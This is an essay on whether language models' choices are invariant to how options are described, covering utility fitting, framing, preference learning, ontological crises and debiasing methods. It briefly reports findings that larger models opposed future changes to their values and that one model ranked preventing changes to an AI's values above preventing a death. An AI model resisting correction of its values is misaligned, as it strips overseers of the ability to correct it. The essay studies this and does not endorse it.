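A language model that books a flight receives a text describing the available tickets, so its choice rule takes descriptions as inputs, whereas the choice function of standard theory takes menus (sets of options). An analyst who wants to treat the model as maximising utility over outcomes must first convert the rule for descriptions into one for menus.

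### When a rule for texts is a rule for menus

Let *m*(*d*) be the menu that text *d* describes, and *g*(*d*) the option the agent picks after reading it. A choice function *c* represents the agent if

*c*(*m*(*d*)) = *g*(*d*) for every text *d*.

An agent's choices can be described by a function *c* from menus to options exactly when the agent picks the same option from any two texts that describe the same menu. This condition is called description invariance. A utility function fits these choices only if *c* is also rationalizable.

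Suppose a website sells a fixed ticket for 200 dollars and a refundable one for 220, and sometimes a bus ticket for 150. It can present the 20-dollar difference as a discount for giving up refunds or as a surcharge for having them. Three agents might choose as follows:

| Menu | Wording | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, refundable | Discount | Refundable | Refundable | Refundable |
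| Fixed, refundable | Surcharge | Fixed | Refundable | Refundable |
| Fixed, refundable, bus | Discount | Refundable | Fixed | Refundable |
| Fixed, refundable, bus | Surcharge | Fixed | Fixed | Refundable |

Agent 3 behaves as if it maximised a utility function that ranks the refundable ticket highest. Agent 1's choices fit one utility function under the discount wording and a different one under the surcharge wording, so no single function fits them all. Agent 2 ignores the wording but switches tickets when the bus is added to the menu, so no utility function fits its choices either. A tester therefore has to vary both the menu and the wording.

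Agent 1 might also be exactly indifferent between the two tickets and let the wording break the tie. Cutting the price of one ticket by a dollar would test this, because an indifferent agent would then choose the cheaper ticket under both wordings. Defining Agent 1's utility over texts would also remove the conflict, but such a function wouldn't predict the agent's choice under a new wording.

Language models choose with probabilities, which makes it easy to find a utility function where there is none. Before it answers A or B, a model calculates a score for each letter, and the scores determine the odds:

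*P*(A) / *P*(B) = *e*^(*s*(A) − *s*(B)).

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that language models turn scores into choice probabilities with the same formula that economists, following Daniel McFadden, use to estimate utilities from choices. If a model picks A over B 73% of the time, A's score is higher by 1. The choices in any single prompt can therefore be represented by utilities. But the model can be said to value the *outcomes* only if the difference is also 1 in other prompts that describe the same two options. In that study, the models' choices between investments were fairly coherent about risk and return but also responded to economically irrelevant features. Further training of an open model showed that the main failures of this kind can be changed.

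Invariance requires a model to rank its possible responses the same way only across prompts that describe the same options. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which treats prompts as states of the world, calls prompt-independent preferences implausible. A good answer to a question about soup is a bad answer to one about tax.

### Whether language models have utility functions

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for attributing utility functions to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They listed each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, ran each prompt ten times.

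They fitted a model from psychology in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where μ is the average utility, σ² its variance and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y*, and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *x* 84% of the time.

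The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, and the value of a gamble came closer to the average value of its prizes. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's utilities, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less in favour of having their values changed in future.

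These results are good evidence of consistency across menus, and Mazeika and his colleagues also tested some changes of wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with similar questions, relabelled the options, and inserted pages of software logs before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes. But none of the changes recast a gain as a loss or emphasised a different side of an outcome, so the tests cannot show how the models would respond if the options themselves were reworded.

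The order of the options affected some choices. When a comparison was close, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and his colleagues interpret this as the way the models express indifference when they have to choose, so they count such a pair as 50–50. They support this interpretation with the finding that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

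That is a reasonable interpretation of a near tie, but the same pattern would appear if the model didn't rank the two outcomes at all. Slightly improving one outcome would help distinguish the two cases. Averaging also removes the inconsistency from the data before anyone fits the utilities. If a model picks *x* over *y* 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, the average is 60%, a mild preference that the model doesn't show under either wording.

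*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes, five models and five settings. In one setting the model answered the question alone, and in the others it answered while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when it answered the question alone.

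The exchange rates were less stable than the rankings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five estimates of their utility ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this gap is due to chance, because imprecise estimates would differ even if the true ratio were the same in every setting. Still, an exchange rate such as ten American lives for one Japanese life requires a stable ratio, not just a stable ranking.

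Trhlik and colleagues also compared the effect of settings with that of ordinary paraphrases, though only for questions such as which country has better "vibes" or is more democratic. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, and paraphrasing did so in 10%. But a new setting changes more than the description of the options. A model that is drafting a Reddit post may pick what it expects the writer to want, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. Their results show limits to how far a measured utility function generalises, but they don't show that the models violate description invariance.

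Other studies suggest that robustness to rewording has to be checked case by case. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for features of a hotel room. Rephrasing changed some estimates considerably, most of all for Llama, and one of GPT-4o's estimates for a room's floor level fell close to zero. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would attend to first, for instance whether, when it starts to rain, they would first attend to a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat. The pattern of choices held when 262 prompts were paraphrased, although the paper warns that other rewordings might matter.

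Even a stable utility function may predict little of what a model does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites earlier work in which measured preferences predicted models' advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

### Learning what a person wants from her choices

Descriptions also matter when an AI agent learns what people want by observing their choices. A travel assistant might learn a person's tastes from her past bookings and then book for her. If it assumes she always picks what she likes best, it will mistake the effect of how the website described the options for a preference.

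Suppose an AI assistant is learning a traveller's preferences from her bookings on a site that ticks the refundable ticket in advance. She keeps buying that ticket, either because she wants refunds or because she accepts whatever is ticked. Say that if she wants refunds, she buys a refundable ticket 90% of the time on any site. If she accepts whatever is ticked, she buys one 90% of the time when the box is ticked and 10% when it isn't. Her bookings on this site are equally likely under both explanations, so no number of them can help the assistant choose between the two. A single refundable booking on a site that leaves the box empty multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by nine. The assistant therefore has to record the frame, meaning how the options were presented, and needs to see her choose under more than one.

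Seeing every frame still isn't enough. Suppose the assistant knows that she always buys the refundable ticket when the box is ticked and the fixed one when it isn't. Three explanations fit:

- She wants refunds, and makes a mistake when the box is empty.
- She wants the cheaper ticket, and makes a mistake when the box is ticked.
- She wants whatever the site recommends, and never makes a mistake.

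They predict the same choice on every site, but they disagree about what the assistant should buy.

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and at least three pairs of planner and reward function fit any behaviour perfectly. She may be fully rational and want exactly what she does, be perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite, or want nothing and follow a planner that ignores rewards.

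Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for the simplest theory that fits doesn't rule out such explanations, because the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Each needs only a description of the person's behaviour and a short rule such as "she wants whatever she does". A realistic account also has to separate her wants from her mistakes, which takes more information. They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

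Preference learning may still work if the designer makes assumptions like those people routinely make about each other, such as that their friends aren't anti-rational and that someone who complains about a purchase regrets it. Goldin and Reck's method for pension choices similarly assumes that someone who chooses the same option under both defaults prefers it. But the theorem shows that observing more bookings can't replace such assumptions. For framing effects, the designer has to decide which features of a description may legitimately matter to the person, and economists disagree about this too.

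### A goal stated in terms the agent stops using

So far, someone else has supplied the agent's description, but an agent that learns can also replace its own description of the world, and its goal may depend on the old one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of its environment.

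A cleaning robot might model a room as having two states, "clean" with a utility of 1 and "dirty" with a utility of 0. It might later adopt a model that tracks how much dust lies on the floor. The new model makes better predictions, but it has no state called "clean" or "dirty", so the robot's utility function doesn't assign a value to any of its states. Until someone assigns utilities to these states, the robot can predict the results of its actions but can't rank them.

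De Blanc suggested finding the mapping between the states of the old and new models that makes them behave as similarly as possible, then using it to transfer the utilities. If a lightly dusty room behaves like a mixture of 60% "clean" and 40% "dirty", its utility is 0.6. This gives a definite answer, but similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar value. Suppose the old model had two rooms that behaved alike, and the goal was to be in the left one. If the new model also has two rooms that behave alike, two mappings fit equally well, and they give the robot opposite goals.

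The advice to define an agent's utility over outcomes and ignore descriptions is complicated by the fact that an agent must represent outcomes in some vocabulary, and whether two outcomes count as the same depends on that vocabulary. Description invariance can require the agent to treat two texts alike if its model represents them as the same outcome, but it doesn't determine how the agent's values should change when the model changes.

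### Standard forms, double wordings and averages

One way designers can reduce an agent's sensitivity to wording is canonicalisation, which means rewriting equivalent descriptions into one standard form before the agent chooses. If *N*(*d*) is the standard form of text *d*, the agent chooses *g*(*N*(*d*)). Equivalent texts have the same standard form, so the agent's choice is invariant across them.

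When Zhang and colleagues tested this on their advice scenarios, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. Two runs of the same wording had previously disagreed about as often, so the remaining changes may be mostly noise. The result is impressive, but this equivalence was especially easy to recognise, since subtracting the chance of success from 100% gives the chance of failure.

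Recognising that two descriptions are equivalent can be very hard. Two insurance policies that depend on 30 yes-or-no conditions might pay out in exactly the same cases, but confirming this by checking every combination of conditions would mean checking more than a billion. Other methods are often faster, but computer scientists know of none that is fast for all such problems. No method can determine, for every pair of computer programs, whether the two do the same thing. An agent that chooses between contracts or pieces of software will therefore sometimes treat equivalent options differently, however well it is designed.

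Someone also has to choose the standard form, and no form is neutral about the reference point. In the disease problem, an agent that values outcomes as prospect theory describes will always take the sure programme if the standard form counts survivors, and will always gamble if it counts deaths. Both forms make the agent consistent, but neither shows which choice is right. A form that gives both numbers still has to put one first. Choosing the shorter description doesn't solve the problem either, since in the marble lotteries it led most people to choose the worse option.

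A designer can show the agent both wordings instead of picking one. Seeing both has made some people more consistent, but others stood by both answers after rereading. The evidence for AI models is weaker, because the information cards that reduced framing effects in Chandramouli and Gernand's study also added new facts. A designer could instead run each wording separately and have the agent consult the user when the answers differ. This requires more runs, but it avoids inventing a preference where the agent has none.

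Averaging over wordings produces a single answer, but it can create a new inconsistency. Suppose an agent ranks three options in this way:

| Wording | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 3 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Under each wording, a utility function fits the agent's choices. If the agent decides by majority vote across the three wordings, its choices no longer depend on which wording it is given. But it chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, which violates transitivity. Averaging the utilities avoids this cycle, but requires them to be on the same scale under every wording. The result also depends on which wordings the designer includes.

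### Changing the model's internal representations

Hwang and colleagues tried to remove the effect from inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Their method, VALIGN, works in three steps:

1. It adds an instruction to step back from how the situation is presented and rely on core values.
2. It asks the model which values guide its decisions, extracts a direction *w* from the hidden state that results, and adds a multiple of *w* to the hidden state when the model makes a choice.
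3. It finds the four directions *v*₁ to *v*₄ in which changes of timing and vividness move the hidden state most, and removes them.

If *h* is the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the push, the new state is

*h*′ = *h** − Σ (*h** · *v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ, where *h** = *h* + α*w*.

They compared the method with other remedies, including an instruction to evaluate the case objectively. The table shows how often a retelling changed the decision, averaged over the three kinds of retelling:

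| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

VALIGN helped in all three models, though only slightly in Mistral. Asking for reasoning before the decision made matters worse, as did the instruction to be objective. But two unrelated answers differ about half the time, so rates this close to 50% suggest that the instruction made the choices nearly arbitrary rather than more sensitive to framing.

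The method can also do harm if a step is left out. Without the third step, changes in timing altered Llama's decision in 45.6% of cases, compared with 30.2% when the method wasn't used at all. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

A lower rate of changed decisions isn't always better. An agent that picked the same option every time would have a rate of zero. A good agent should sometimes change its decision when a value-laden retelling changes the facts as well as the emphasis.

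### Explaining the consequences

A designer can also choose the description that helps the agent decide well, without trying to make all descriptions have the same effect. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this with tasks that have a known best strategy. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 30 dollars to a bidder and the best rival bid is 28. She gains 2 dollars if she bids 30 but nothing if she bids 27. Bidding less than her value never lowers the price she pays, so she should bid exactly her value.

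Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, bid 2.67 dollars too little on average. In many of their written plans, the models aimed to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bid. Adding a description of both possible outcomes, with the remark that the bid decides whether the bidder wins and not what she pays, reduced the average shortfall to 1.13 dollars. Describing the auction in terms of gains left the shortfall at 2.51 dollars, and describing it in terms of losses from an initial sum increased the shortfall to 3.44.

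The second task matched students with schools by a procedure in which an honest ranking is always best. The models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Describing what happens after an acceptance or a rejection reduced this to 1.7%, and explaining that a rejection only redirects an application reduced it to 0.2%. Wording the task in terms of gains or losses mostly made the rankings worse.

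A perfect reasoner would have learned nothing from the explanations, because the rules already implied them. The models' improvement is therefore a failure of invariance, though a useful one. The improvement also supports choosing a standard form that spells out consequences over one that is merely short or balanced. When the researchers encouraged more thought by asking the models to consider the worst case for each bid, the models' plans mentioned worst cases much more often, but their bids hardly changed.

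The evidence for the auction explanation is only moderately strong. The explanation's effect was statistically significant as one of four planned comparisons, but fell just short of significance when Zhu and colleagues corrected for all 20 comparisons they ran. The models were also fairly old, and more capable ones already bid so well that they had little room to improve.

### Whether an AI agent should satisfy invariance

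In some respects, the case for invariance is stronger for AI agents than for people. A seller can test thousands of wordings on a copy of a shopping agent and use the one that earns the most. Two patients who describe the same odds differently may get different advice from the same system. Developers who test an agent under one description also need to know that it will behave similarly under others. Mazeika and his colleagues proposed changing models' utilities, and trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Such control is of little use if the new utilities depend on how a question is phrased.

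But consistency doesn't make an agent's values good. If GPT-4o really did value lives in some countries above lives in others, making it do so however the question was worded would not improve it.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, rejecting the view that AI systems should maximise expected utility, with utilities that match human preferences. They argue that people's values are richer than a ranking and that some can't be put on a common scale, so a rational agent may leave some options unranked. They would rather have AI systems follow norms that suit their role, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

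This is a good argument against requiring completeness, but it does little to weaken the case for description invariance. An agent that doesn't rank surgery against radiation can still report the same thing whether it reads survival or mortality statistics. A norm for assistants could also require this consistency, since most patients would object to advice that depended on whether the leaflet counted survivors or deaths. The two views differ more on what the agent should do if it has to choose. A utility maximiser consults its ranking, while Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues would have the agent consult the norms of its role, which might require it to ask the patient.

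The stronger objection to strict invariance is that a user's wording can carry information, for instance about how worried she is. An agent that converts every message into a standard form and deletes the original can't notice this. One way to keep the information is to let the wording affect the agent's beliefs but not its values. After reading text *d*, the agent would choose the option *x* with the highest

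Σ *P*(*o* | *x*, *d*) *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, including how well each suits this user. The text appears in the probabilities and nowhere in the utility function. Two wordings may then lead to different choices, but only if they give the agent different evidence.

This rule is hard to enforce because an analyst can explain any change of choice by supposing that the wording changed the agent's beliefs, just as economists can explain any choice by redefining the options. To test the explanation, a researcher could ask the agent for its probabilities separately, or tell it that a coin toss selected the wording. If the agent believes the wording was random and its choice still changes with it, the wording has affected something other than its beliefs about the options.
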